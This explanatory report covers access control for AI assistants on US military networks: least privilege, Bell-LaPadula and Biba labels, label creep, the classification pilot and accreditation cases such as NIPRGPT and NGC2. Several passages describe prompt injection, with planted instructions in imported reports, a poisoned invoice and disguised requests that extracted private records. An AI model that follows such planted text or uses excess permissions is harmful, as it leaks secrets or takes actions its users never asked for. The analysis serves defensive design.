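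Most of these measures blocked the removal of data or monitored users. However, *One Year After Collateral Murder Release, DOD’s Networks Are Still Glaring Security Problem*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, noted that the State Department reduced the number of people who could read its cables by moving the database to JWICS, a top-secret network. On SIPRNet itself, analysts could presumably still read material far outside their jobs.

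Edward Snowden was a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii and had worked as a systems administrator, a job that involves keeping servers running and moving files. Administrators need to handle documents but not to read them, and ordinary systems rarely separate the two kinds of access. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The NSA's director, Gen. Keith Alexander, then announced that sensitive administrative work would require two people acting together, which is a simple form of separation of privilege. He also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent, largely through automation. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced its number of privileged users.

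Jack Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained network equipment for an intelligence unit. His job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to JWICS. He used that access to read intelligence about the war in Ukraine, which his job didn't require, and from 2022 he posted classified material to a chat group on Discord. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and had told him to stop, but that some of them failed to report everything they knew. The unit had also invited support staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, which made it harder to question anyone's need to know. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Defense Department tightened its controls on secure rooms and top-secret documents.

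All three had the clearance their access required, so the part of the rule that a computer can check worked as designed. The need-to-know part failed because it depended on the user's restraint or on a supervisor willing to act.

### Why one assistant needs so many permissions

Developers of a single-purpose program can list what it does and request matching permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, gives the example of Android phones, where an app's developer knows its tasks and can choose from a set of permissions before anyone installs it. Agents, by contrast, "do not compute fixed tasks". The user describes the job in ordinary language, long after the developers have finished building the agent.

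Let P(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs. If an operator fixes the assistant's permissions in advance, the grant G has to contain P(t) for every task that staff may bring to it. The smallest grant that does so is the union of all the sets:

G = P(t₁) ∪ P(t₂) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)

A task t needs none of the permissions in G that fall outside P(t). Adding a new kind of task can enlarge G but never shrink it. G satisfies least privilege for the assistant as a whole, because each permission in it is needed by at least one task, but it violates the principle on nearly every request.

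At the headquarters, the surplus shows up as open routes from reading to acting:

| What the assistant may do | Reading tools | Acting tools | Open routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the fixed grant | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Send a colleague one shared file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarise an imported report | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An officer who wants a summary of a report gets an assistant with six open routes, though summarizing needs none of them. If the report contains a planted instruction, it could cause the assistant to use the message tool or the order form.

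Giving an assistant the union of the tools its tasks need can also open routes between tools that no task needs. Suppose staff only ask it to send out a maintenance schedule from the shared files and to order what a unit has requested by email. Each task needs one route, from a reading tool to an acting tool. But an assistant with both reading tools and both acting tools has four routes. The two extra routes let it send out text from a mailbox and place orders based on something in a shared file.

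Counting tools understates the excess privilege, because one tool usually gives access to many objects. If the shared store holds 40,000 files and the message tool reaches 2,000 people, the single open route between them allows 80 million combinations of file and recipient, and the officer wanted only one. A stricter application would fill in the file and the recipient itself and leave the model to write only the covering note.

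Ordinary software has run with more permissions than it needs for decades. A command shell, the program in which a user types commands, has all of the user's permissions, and hardly anyone limits it to those the task requires. The excess matters mainly when the user makes a mistake or the code has a flaw, because a shell runs what the user types. An assistant's next tool call, however, depends on all the text in its context, so whoever wrote any of that text may be able to use the assistant's excess permissions even when the software works as its developers intended. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

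Agencies can reduce the combined set of privileges an assistant holds by offering several narrow assistants instead of a general one, in line with NIST's advice about extra roles. This works for routine jobs such as filling in supply forms, but less well for tasks that need several kinds of access. An officer who asks whether a closed bridge will delay Thursday's deliveries needs an assistant that can read both the news and the shared files, and then probably message the drivers. Such requests are much of the reason for having a general-purpose assistant.

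### Giving the assistant the user's own permissions

The usual approach is to give the assistant the same permissions as its current user. If a logistics officer can't open a personnel file, the assistant can't open it for the officer either. This reuses access decisions that the agency has already made and keeps one person from reaching another's data through a shared tool. It would also correct two of the overly broad permissions that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

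Limiting the assistant to the officer's own permissions would change nothing in the six-tool example. The officer may read all three sources, send messages and submit orders, so the assistant inherits all six routes. OpenSSH similarly gives a new worker the user's full permissions after a login. Provos and colleagues saw little harm in that, because a user who has logged in can already run any command. But the commands in OpenSSH come from the user, whereas an assistant's context mixes the user's request with text from strangers.

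Users also tend to hold far more access than they use. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that some of a system's protection comes from outside the computer, from "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences". On a large network, much of that protection is ignorance. An officer who can open 50,000 files and reads 20 each working day would need about ten years to read them all. The officer doesn't know where most of them are, has no time to look, and has some idea of which ones are other people's business. None of these limits is recorded as a permission, so an assistant that inherits the officer's access can open all 50,000 files, and its search tool can go through them in seconds.

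Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Asking a clerk for a paper file is a prescript of sorts. An assistant that searches everything for every question removes that chance unless its developers restore it.

A search is mostly harmless if the results appear only on the screen of an officer who is entitled to see them, though staff will come across secrets they would never have looked for, and a future leaker like Chelsea Manning could collect documents with less effort. Once the assistant can also send messages, limiting searches to what the officer may see is no longer enough, because the text could reach people who aren't entitled to see it.

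Inherited permissions also make it harder to tell who did what, because a log that shows only the officer's name doesn't distinguish the officer's actions from the model's. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. An application can then allow a tool call only if the user has permission for it and the assistant's own, smaller set of permissions also includes it. For example, the application could block an assistant from ordering fuel even when the officer using it is allowed to.

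### Narrowing the grant

Agencies can remove access their users don't need before they connect an assistant to the rest. NIST's control on accounts, AC-2, already requires them to review accounts at an interval they choose and to notify account managers when someone's need to know changes. The 2009 executive order requires them to update their routine distribution lists for classified information at least once a year. Removing unneeded access also protects against careless and disloyal people, so it would be worth doing even without assistants. But it is slow, and the NSA's difficulty after 2013 suggests that privileged access is hard to cut even soon after a disaster. Analysts also can't always tell in advance which document will matter, which was the legitimate reason for putting the cables on SIPRNet.

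If an assistant needs broad read access, an operator can limit its ability to act instead. If the headquarters assistant keeps all three reading tools but loses both acting tools, it has 3 × 0 = 0 routes from reading to acting. The Defense Department took roughly this approach with its personnel after Manning's leaks, leaving SIPRNet readable but disabling the disc drives.

Permissions can also expire. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend credentials that lapse when a job is complete, and "just-in-time" credentials, issued at the moment of need, for privileged or high-impact actions. Expiry stops permissions from accumulating and makes a stolen credential less useful. It does little against an instruction hidden in a document that the assistant reads while the permission is active, because the assistant can make a harmful tool call within seconds. Expiry also raises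 a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described in withdrawing access from someone who is using a file. Cutting the user off at once can badly disrupt the work, but waiting until the user has finished may be unacceptable. If an agent's permission lapses halfway through a list of supply orders, only some of the orders will have been placed, and someone has to have decided beforehand what happens next.

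Granting permissions task by task avoids the union, because each request gets P(t) instead of G. But someone or something has to work out P(t). If a language model does it from the user's wording, the safeguard depends on a component that can misread the request or be misled, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the reliable translation of ordinary language into enforceable rules as unsolved. Part of the difficulty is that a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning that software can test. A cruder method that works today is for the headquarters to offer a menu of task types, such as "summarise a report", "send a file" and "place an order", each with a fixed set of tools. Staff would lose some flexibility, and a person would handle the occasional request that fits no menu item.

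The assistant must also be unable to expand its own privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that to learn whether a user can access a file, one must also ask whether the user can change who may access it, and then who can change that. The joint guidance accordingly bars agents from altering their own privileges. It recommends that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a human also approve the riskiest. Approval by several agents is safer than approval by one only if the agents fail independently. If two copies of one model read the same report, a single deceptive passage may well mislead both.

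A menu leaves one gap, because text from earlier tasks stays in the conversation. Suppose the officer asks for a summary of a partner report, and the application opens only the tool that reads imported material. That task has no routes. The officer then asks the assistant to send a colleague the maintenance schedule, so the application closes the first tool and opens two others, which create one route. But the partner report is still in the context, so its author can now influence the message. This opens a route from imported reports to outgoing messages that no single grant included. To close it, the application has to clear the context between tasks, or track where each piece of text came from and refuse actions on that basis.

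## Classification labels and the flow of information

A label on data records how secret the data is or how far to trust its source. In the 1970s, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit contractor for the US Air Force, worked out rules for what a program may read and write based on these labels. The rules suit AI assistants because the researchers assumed that any program might misuse what it had read.

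### Secrecy: no read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described a general mathematical model of a computer system, with exact meanings for "security" and "compromise". The model has subjects, which are active things such as running programs, and objects, which are things that programs use, such as files. Each has a secrecy level. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, summarised the model in two rules:

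- No read up: a subject may not read an object above its own level.
- No write down: a subject may not move information to an object at a lower level.

The first rule is the ordinary clearance requirement. The second is needed because cleared officers work through programs, which don't share the officers' legal duty not to copy secrets into public files. Bell (1974) gave the reasoning in the third volume of the MITRE series *Secure Computer Systems*. A program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy the contents across. The system's records would still list the second file as unclassified, so the system could no longer control who read the secrets. The rule therefore forbids this combination of permissions even if nothing has leaked, and it applies equally to malicious, faulty and misled programs.

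Bell also gave each subject a current level, which may be lower than its user's clearance. An officer cleared for secret can open an unclassified session, in which the software can write unclassified documents but can't open secret ones.

### Trust: the rules reversed

The secrecy rules don't protect data from corruption. By themselves they would let an unclassified program add text to a secret file, because no secret moves down. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. No secrecy level suits a file that everyone should be able to read and almost nobody should be able to change. Biba therefore added a second label for integrity, or trustworthiness, with its own rules:

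| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Trust (Biba's strict policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read data | At or below its own level | At or above its own level |
| A program may write data | At or above its own level | At or below its own level |

Biba's rules also allow a program to call only programs at or below its own level of trust, so a program that handles strangers' text can't start one that places orders.

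The strict policy would keep a trusted assistant from reading a foreign press report. Under a looser version, the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level of trust drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. It may then lose permission to change files it needs for its job, and can regain that permission only by restarting. Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior". He also described a ring policy, under which a program can read anything and keep its level, but has to check the data itself. An assistant without labels works much like a program under the ring policy, with the model doing the checking.

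### Lattices and joins

A military secrecy label has a level and a set of compartments, which are subject areas with their own access lists. Landwehr gives the order between two labels, where a and b are levels and c and d are sets of compartments:

(a, c) ≥ (b, d) if and only if a ≥ b and c ⊇ d

A person can read a document only if their clearance level is at least as high as the document's and their compartments include all of the document's. Some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, someone with a top-secret clearance and no compartments can't read a "secret, NUCLEAR" document, and someone cleared for "secret, NUCLEAR" can't read a top-secret one.

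Any two labels do, however, have a join, which is the lowest label at or above both:

(a, c) ⊔ (b, d) = (max(a, b), c ∪ d)

A report that draws on both those documents is therefore labeled "top secret, NUCLEAR". A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a meet. The meet of two labels is the highest label at or below both.

Trust fits the same scheme. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put secrecy and trust labels on all the data an agent processes. The join takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust, because text made partly from an unreliable source is unreliable:

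(secret, trusted) ⊔ (unclassified, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

### Labels on the six-tool assistant

Suppose the invented headquarters labels its shared files secret and trusted, and its imported reports unclassified and untrusted. The depot's ordering system may receive secret data but accepts only trusted input. The message tool can send to colleagues cleared for secret material and to a partner's office that may receive only unclassified material. Every message carries its label, so a colleague can see when the message draws on an untrusted source.

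| What the context holds | Its label | Message to a cleared colleague | Message to the partner | Supply request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported report | Unclassified, untrusted | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked by the trust rule |
| Shared files | Secret, trusted | Allowed | Blocked by the secrecy rule | Allowed |
| Both | Secret, untrusted | Allowed | Blocked by the secrecy rule | Blocked by the trust rule |

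An officer who asks about a closed bridge and then about the affected deliveries ends up in the bottom row. The assistant can still warn a colleague, but it can't write to the partner or order anything. It can't write to the partner even about the bridge alone, because the shared files are now in the context.

The trust rule applies whether or not the report contains a planted instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. An attacker put their account number on the invoice. The agent takes exactly the steps its user wanted, but the attacker's data determines where the money goes. Software that only looked for suspicious instructions could miss this. A trust label that stays with the saved invoice would block the payment.

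### Label creep

An assistant's drafts need labels too, and the safe choice is the join of everything the assistant has read. An early system worked this way. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a running record for each job, which he called the "high-water mark" after the ring that water leaves on a bathtub. If H is the record and ℓ is the label of the next file that the job opens, then:

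H(new) = H(old) ⊔ ℓ

ADEPT-50 labeled every new file with the current value of H, which could rise during a session but never fall. According to Landwehr, the system ran in several places in the Pentagon and users found its interface acceptable, but the policy could give files higher labels than they needed. If staff routinely have to lower labels, a mistaken or dishonest reduction is harder to notice.

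Assistants raise the mark faster than people do because they read more. Suppose one passage in 50 in a shared store belongs to a restricted compartment, and each question brings ten random passages into the context. The chance that the context includes restricted material after n passages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 percent after one question, 64 percent after five and 87 percent after ten. Real searches aren't random, but a long conversation will still tend to accumulate the labels of the passages the assistant retrieves.

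The drafts then go back into the shared store with their high labels, and later searches find them. Trust levels fall in the same way. Biba considered a policy that lowered the trust of files as well as programs, and concluded that careless use would bring everything down to the lowest level. At that point the labels are no use for telling files apart, and the headquarters has to stop using the assistant for orders or start overriding the rules.

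Labels that list people also become more restrictive as documents are combined. Costa and colleagues describe a label that names a document's authorised readers. Joining two of these labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the officer, a planner and a driver may read one file, and the officer, the planner and a clerk may read another, only the officer and the planner may read a summary of the two. If the summary draws on a few more files, the officer may be the only person allowed to read it.

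The main remedy is to keep contexts separate. Starting a new conversation for each task works like Biba's restart, provided any saved notes keep their labels. Some assistants that enforce labels in software can also keep a document out of the context when its label would restrict later actions.

Even so, strict rules prevent a lot of useful work. Girrens and Wang tested their design on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. It completed 53.0 percent of them without label checks and 29.0 percent with them. On a version in which later requests relied on earlier results, the figure fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. Most of the drop occurred because the checks blocked plans in which outside data affected a trusted action. Many of those plans were legitimate, as when a user wants to pay a genuine invoice from an outside supplier.

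### Lowering a label

Declassification is a decision to remove data's secrecy label, and downgrading is a decision to lower it, often after someone has taken out the sensitive parts. The equivalent decision for trust is called endorsement, as when an officer telephones a supplier to confirm an account number. Without such decisions, labels could only become more restrictive.

Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, no program may change the level of a file in use. Bell therefore exempted certain trusted subjects from the ban on writing information to a lower level, but only after someone had shown that they would not mix information of different levels. As Landwehr pointed out, the model gives few criteria for deciding which programs qualify. Builders then have to choose between blocking a lot of safe work and relying heavily on exempt programs.

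A language model is a poor candidate for this exemption. Nobody can show in advance what it will do with every text, and the person who wants the secret may have written some of the text the model uses to decide. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that held fictional people's private records. One defence instructed the model to verify who was asking and get the owner's consent before it released anything. Outsiders who disguised their purpose still obtained between 43.8 and 75.6 percent of the private items, including health information. The defence failed because the model did not detect that it was disclosing private data, so it never started the checks.

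Shim and colleagues then moved the check into software that intercepts every attempt to write or share. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3 percent, and the assistant completed 72.4 percent of legitimate tasks, close to the best rival defence's 75.9 percent. The software still uses a model to decide whether a message reveals a protected record, but that model compares only the record and the message and has no access to the conversation. The tests did not cover prompt injection. A 3 percent leak rate might be acceptable for someone's calendar, but a single leak from a secret network can do serious damage.

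Narrower outputs are easier to judge. In 1981 Landwehr expected that computers would be able to remove secrets from highly formatted data within a few years, but doubted that anyone could write a program to do it for all kinds of text. An answer chosen from n fixed options reveals at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no reveals at most one bit. A paragraph of free text can state a full set of coordinates or hide them in its wording or spacing. Small releases also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, enough to find a unit on a map of a million squares.

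### When harmless facts combine

Landwehr illustrates the aggregation problem with a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and the caption could each be unclassified on their own but might be top secret together.

Unclassified facts can reveal classified information when combined. The join can't detect this, because unclassified ⊔ unclassified = unclassified. At the headquarters, a fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a road closure might each be harmless, while a summary of all three reveals the date of an operation. The assistant would apply the join correctly and still mislabel the summary as unclassified.

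Totals can reveal secrets too. Suppose an officer may see the combined stock of any group of depots but not the stock of any individual depot. If twelve depots hold 4,600 pumps and eleven of them hold 4,350, the twelfth holds 250. Landwehr cites studies showing that databases that answer statistical questions are relatively easy to exploit this way.

Combining sources is much of what staff want from an assistant, but nobody can check every combination in advance. A store of 40,000 files contains about 800 million pairs, and far more groups of three. An agency can give all summaries from certain collections a higher minimum label, but this adds to over-classification. Alternatively, it can have a person review what leaves the network, which works only if the reviewer knows what the recipient has already received.

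### What a shared search reveals

Landwehr also described a "browsing problem", in which a user secretly looks through every file that their clearance allows. An assistant does much the same when it searches for the answer to an ordinary question. If a manager has saved a staff review in a folder open to the whole headquarters, the mistake may go unnoticed for years because nobody looks there, but the assistant will find the review as soon as someone asks who might leave the depot.

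The search index needs protection as well. Bell observed that a file's name may itself be secret, and that the directory listing it must then be secret too. An index holds names and extracts from every file it covers, so its label is the join of all their labels. The software has to remove forbidden results before the model or the user sees any trace of them. Even a notice that two results are hidden reveals that the files exist. Landwehr reports an older form of this flaw, in which a program could learn something from the code the system returned when it refused a request.

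Retrieval software usually cuts documents into passages. In a military document, each paragraph can have its own classification, and the document as a whole usually takes the highest of these. If the software gives every passage the document's label, an unclassified paragraph about spare parts in a secret document is labeled secret. If it drops the markings when it cuts the text, a secret paragraph may enter the assistant's context without a label.

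### Training on classified data

Retrieval at least leaves files outside the model, where software can check their labels on each request. Training instead adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and every training document can affect many of them. The weights contain no labels for software to check when a particular user asks a question.

The cautious rule is to give the whole model the join of its training data:

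L(model) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

If one of a million training documents were labeled NUCLEAR, the model and all its answers would fall in that compartment, and staff without access could not use the model even to draft a leave notice. Training a separate model for each combination of compartments would avoid this, but ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. It is more practical to train only on material that all the intended users may see and to use retrieval for the rest.

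Label-tracking designs also depend on what a model has learned. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and public. A model trained on secrets would not be public. It is also doubtful that commercial models count as trusted by Biba's strict standard, because developers train them partly on text by strangers.

According to the published evidence, using ChatGPT Mil or Claude Gov does not train them. Someone would have to train a new version deliberately, and could decide its classification label before anyone used it.

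### Air gaps and cross-domain solutions

An air gap keeps outsiders from connecting to a secret network and stops an assistant on that network from sending data straight to the internet. This enforces "no write down" at the edge of the network but not inside it. The assistant can still send compartmented material to someone on the network who lacks access, or order fuel because of a false report. People can also carry data across the gap, as Chelsea Manning did.

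Cross-domain solutions are deliberate openings in that barrier. The secrecy rules allow a one-way device to bring unclassified news up to a secret network, because information may move to a higher level. The same transfer can break the trust rules by putting strangers' text beside trusted files. Filters on the device can reject malicious code and unexpected file types, but they will pass a properly formatted report that contains a false statement. The headquarters can limit the harm by labelling everything that arrives through the device as untrusted and keeping that label on every copy.

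Moving data to a lower classification level is harder because the device must release only what is safe. It can check file formats, search for forbidden words and read the label. If an assistant summarises a secret file and the software labels the summary unclassified, a device that relies on the label will let it through. The summary may also pass the word search if it uses different words from the file. A human reviewer might catch it, but probably less reliably as the number of summaries grows.

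### The October 2026 classification pilot

All of these controls rely on labels that have already been assigned. The Defense Department's October 2026 pilot tests whether AI can help assign them. The memo ordering the pilot calls for deployment to start within six months, according to DefenseScoop. The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force's top civilian official will be responsible for the trial. The department did not immediately say which models it would use.

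The current classification system is a poor benchmark. Hundreds of officials have the authority to make the initial decision to classify information, and an August notice to industry described outdated software and high error rates. The think-tank researcher Josh Wallin told DefenseScoop that over-classification can keep information from allies who need it. He also thought most information was not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much.

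The dangerous errors are labels that are too low, because every later control will follow them. If a model mislabelled 1 percent of the department's backlog of about 140 million pages, and a tenth of those labels were too low, 140,000 pages would have too little protection. Errors in original decisions also spread, because other staff rely on them to mark new documents. Hundreds of officials make different mistakes, whereas one model may make the same mistake on every similar page. A repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, but also more useful to an adversary who finds it first. Wallin added that faster sharing could expose secrets through partners with weaker security.

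Labelling documents one at a time will also miss secrets that emerge only when documents are combined. Under Biba's rules, a label that a model produces after reading a document deserves no more trust than the document itself, because the document's author may have influenced the label. The department could let the model raise labels without approval and require an official to approve every reduction. This would protect secrets, but the declassification that the memo is meant to speed up would still have to wait for officials.

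Wallin questioned whether the pilot was long enough, since it takes a large sample to show that an error is rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one page in 10,000 has a dangerously low label, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen pages and find no such error.

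## What accreditation certifies

Before an AI tool can run on a government network, a named official has to accept the risk in writing. This acceptance is the authorization to operate, or ATO, and accreditation is the process of assessment and approval that leads to it. Assessors can check fairly reliably whether a system has access controls, logs and up-to-date software, but it is much harder for them to predict what a language model will do with the permissions those controls allow.

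### Six steps and a signature

US agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. The Defense Department applies it through an instruction that it reissued in July 2022, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). After some preparation, the process has six steps. For the assistant at the invented headquarters, they would run as follows:

1. **Categorize.** The system's owner describes the assistant and draws a boundary around its parts. The owner then rates the harm if someone stole its information, corrupted it or cut off access to it. Each rating is low, moderate or high.
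2. **Select.** The owner takes a standard set of controls for those ratings from NIST's catalogue and adjusts it to suit the system.
3. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and write down how each one works.
4. **Assess.** An assessor tests the controls and reports what failed. The owner writes a plan, with dates, for fixing the failures.
5. **Authorize.** The authorizing official reads the plans, the test results and the list of unfixed weaknesses, and decides whether the headquarters may run the assistant.
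6. **Monitor.** The owner watches for new weaknesses and reports changes. The official can withdraw the approval.

The authorizing official is a senior person who answers for the system. Staff can prepare everything, but under NIST's rules only the official can make the decision and sign it. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk to the agency's mission, property and people, to other organisations and to the country. An ATO therefore doesn't certify that a system is secure. An official may approve a system with many known weaknesses because the mission needs it and the plan for fixing them looks good enough. The official can also attach conditions, approve the system only for testing, or refuse.

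Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who directs DISA, described one risk he would refuse. In his example, an agent changes a network's configuration in a way he doesn't understand while an infantryman in combat depends on that network for radio contact. "I cannot accept the risk that you're severing communications," he said (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). Stanton wants the people who deploy an agent to know what it is doing, and an agent could pass every test in the fourth step without meeting that requirement.

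### Which rules apply to which system

Four sets of rules adapt this process to different kinds of system:

| Rules | What they cover | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program | Cloud services that federal agencies use for unclassified work | A shared assessment that many agencies can reuse |
| Impact levels | Cloud services for the Defense Department | Further requirements, which rise with the sensitivity of the data |
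| CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems | National security systems, which include all classified ones | Separate ratings for secrecy, integrity and availability |
| ICD 503, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies' systems | A common approach to risk, and the expectation that agencies will reuse one another's assessments |

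The separate ratings in CNSSI 1253 matter for assistants. On ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings sets the category for the whole system:

category = max(secrecy, integrity, availability)

CNSSI 1253 keeps all three ratings separate, which gives 27 possible categories instead of 3. Suppose the headquarters first runs an assistant that only searches secret files and drafts text, and rates it high for secrecy and low for integrity and availability. If the headquarters then adds the tool that orders fuel, a corrupted answer can send fuel to the wrong place, so the integrity rating should rise. Under the ordinary rule, the category stays high, and nothing on the form shows that the assistant can now order fuel. Under CNSSI 1253, the change would be visible, provided that someone repeats the first step after adding the tool. The ordinary rule's advantage is that a high category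 brings the strictest standard controls for all three.

An assistant usually depends on more than one approval. DISA approves a cloud service at an impact level, and the organisation that builds an assistant on that service needs its own ATO for the assistant. The organisation can inherit controls from the cloud provider, such as guarded buildings, encryption and backups, without testing them again. But it has to decide for itself whether the assistant may email files, because the provider never made that decision.

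Reciprocity means that one organisation accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. Without it, a vendor with twenty government customers might go through the same tests twenty times. The Defense Department's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) describes reciprocity with FedRAMP at Impact Level 2, the lowest level. An official at the accepting organisation still has to decide whether to accept the risk, and may know of a use that the first organisation's official never considered.

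### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot with document retrieval for the military's unclassified network. It had 80,000 users within three months. The Army blocked it in April 2025, although the Air Force had authorized it, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025).

The approval was thorough on paper. The Air Force stated that NIPRGPT met CNSSI 1253 and was approved at Impact Level 5, that independent assessors had checked its controls, and that a certified military red team, which simulates attacks, had tested both the infrastructure and the models. The system logged all interactions and could not access anything outside its authorized boundary.

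Army officials gave two overlapping reasons for blocking NIPRGPT. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, praised NIPRGPT as a way to gain experience but said "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable". He was most concerned about personal information and, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer, said the service wanted a "governance framework for AI used in a production state". The Army could also block NIPRGPT more easily because it had its own tools to offer, including CamoGPT and a new language-model workspace.

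Both services may have been right. The Air Force's FAQ, cleared for release three months after the block, forbids users to enter personal information into NIPRGPT. If that rule already applied in April, the Army was worried about a use that the Air Force's approval didn't cover, or about staff who would ignore the rule. Outsiders can't settle the question because the Air Force treats the details of the accreditation as controlled information. Neither service reported a break-in or data loss. The disagreement was over how much risk to accept, which reciprocity can't resolve even when the shared evidence is good.

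In its FAQ, the Air Force also made users responsible for checking whether the model's answers were true, and warned them that combining data could make the result more sensitive than its parts. An assessor can confirm that the system encrypts a file, but under this approval each user had to notice when a summary of several files had become too sensitive for the system.

NIPRGPT had reached 700,000 users when the Air Force shut it down in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil.

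### The command-and-control memo

Chiulli was also the authorizing official for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield network. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and, like an AI assistant, puts many tools and data sources behind a single interface. The defense company Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms.

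On September 5, 2025, Chiulli wrote an internal memo that soon reached the press. "We cannot control who sees what", he wrote, and he concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carried a Reuters report, lists the main failings:

- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
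- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

In the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks, only the need-to-know check had failed, whereas the NGC2 prototype lacked the clearance check as well. It also had no log, so investigators would have had no record of who had taken what. The memo described an exposure, but the published accounts do not report that anyone exploited it.

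Chiulli blamed the way the team was working as well as the software. He saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities were found in its platform. Garciga said that the memo was part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce weaknesses. These replies don't contradict the memo. A prototype can improve a lot in the four weeks between a memo and a news report, and Palantir's platform could have been sound while other companies' applications were not.

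The Army continued with NGC2 and in June 2026 settled on a common data layer for it, led by Anduril with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army had asked for $4 billion for the next fiscal year to continue testing and building it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it entered the operational environment, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

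The evidence for these repairs comes from the Army and its suppliers, who have published less about who can now see which information than about code scanning. Still, the case shows what accreditation does well. An assessor can log in as a user without a secret clearance, try to open a secret file, and see whether it opens. The test will give the same result tomorrow if nobody changes the software.

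### Approval without an expiry date

In the military, an ATO has typically lasted up to three years, and many programmes have treated it as the end of the work. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) says that the department has concentrated on obtaining ATOs and "falls short" on monitoring risk afterwards. GovCIO Media & Research reported that a continuous authorization doesn't expire as long as the system maintains the required level of security in real time.

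Under a continuous authority to operate, an official approves how an organisation builds and monitors software, so each new version doesn't need a new signature. To qualify, according to ExecutiveGov, the organisation has to show that it continuously monitors its controls, actively defends against attacks, and builds software on an approved design with a secure supply chain. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) starts from an existing authority to operate and reserves the decision for the service's chief information officer.

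In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework, which it criticised for "static checklists" and assessments that captured only a "snapshot in time". The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Once a system goes into use, automated monitoring tracks it in real time through dashboards and alerts. The construct's ten principles include automation, reciprocity and a constant ATO. Shery Thomas, an IT official at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

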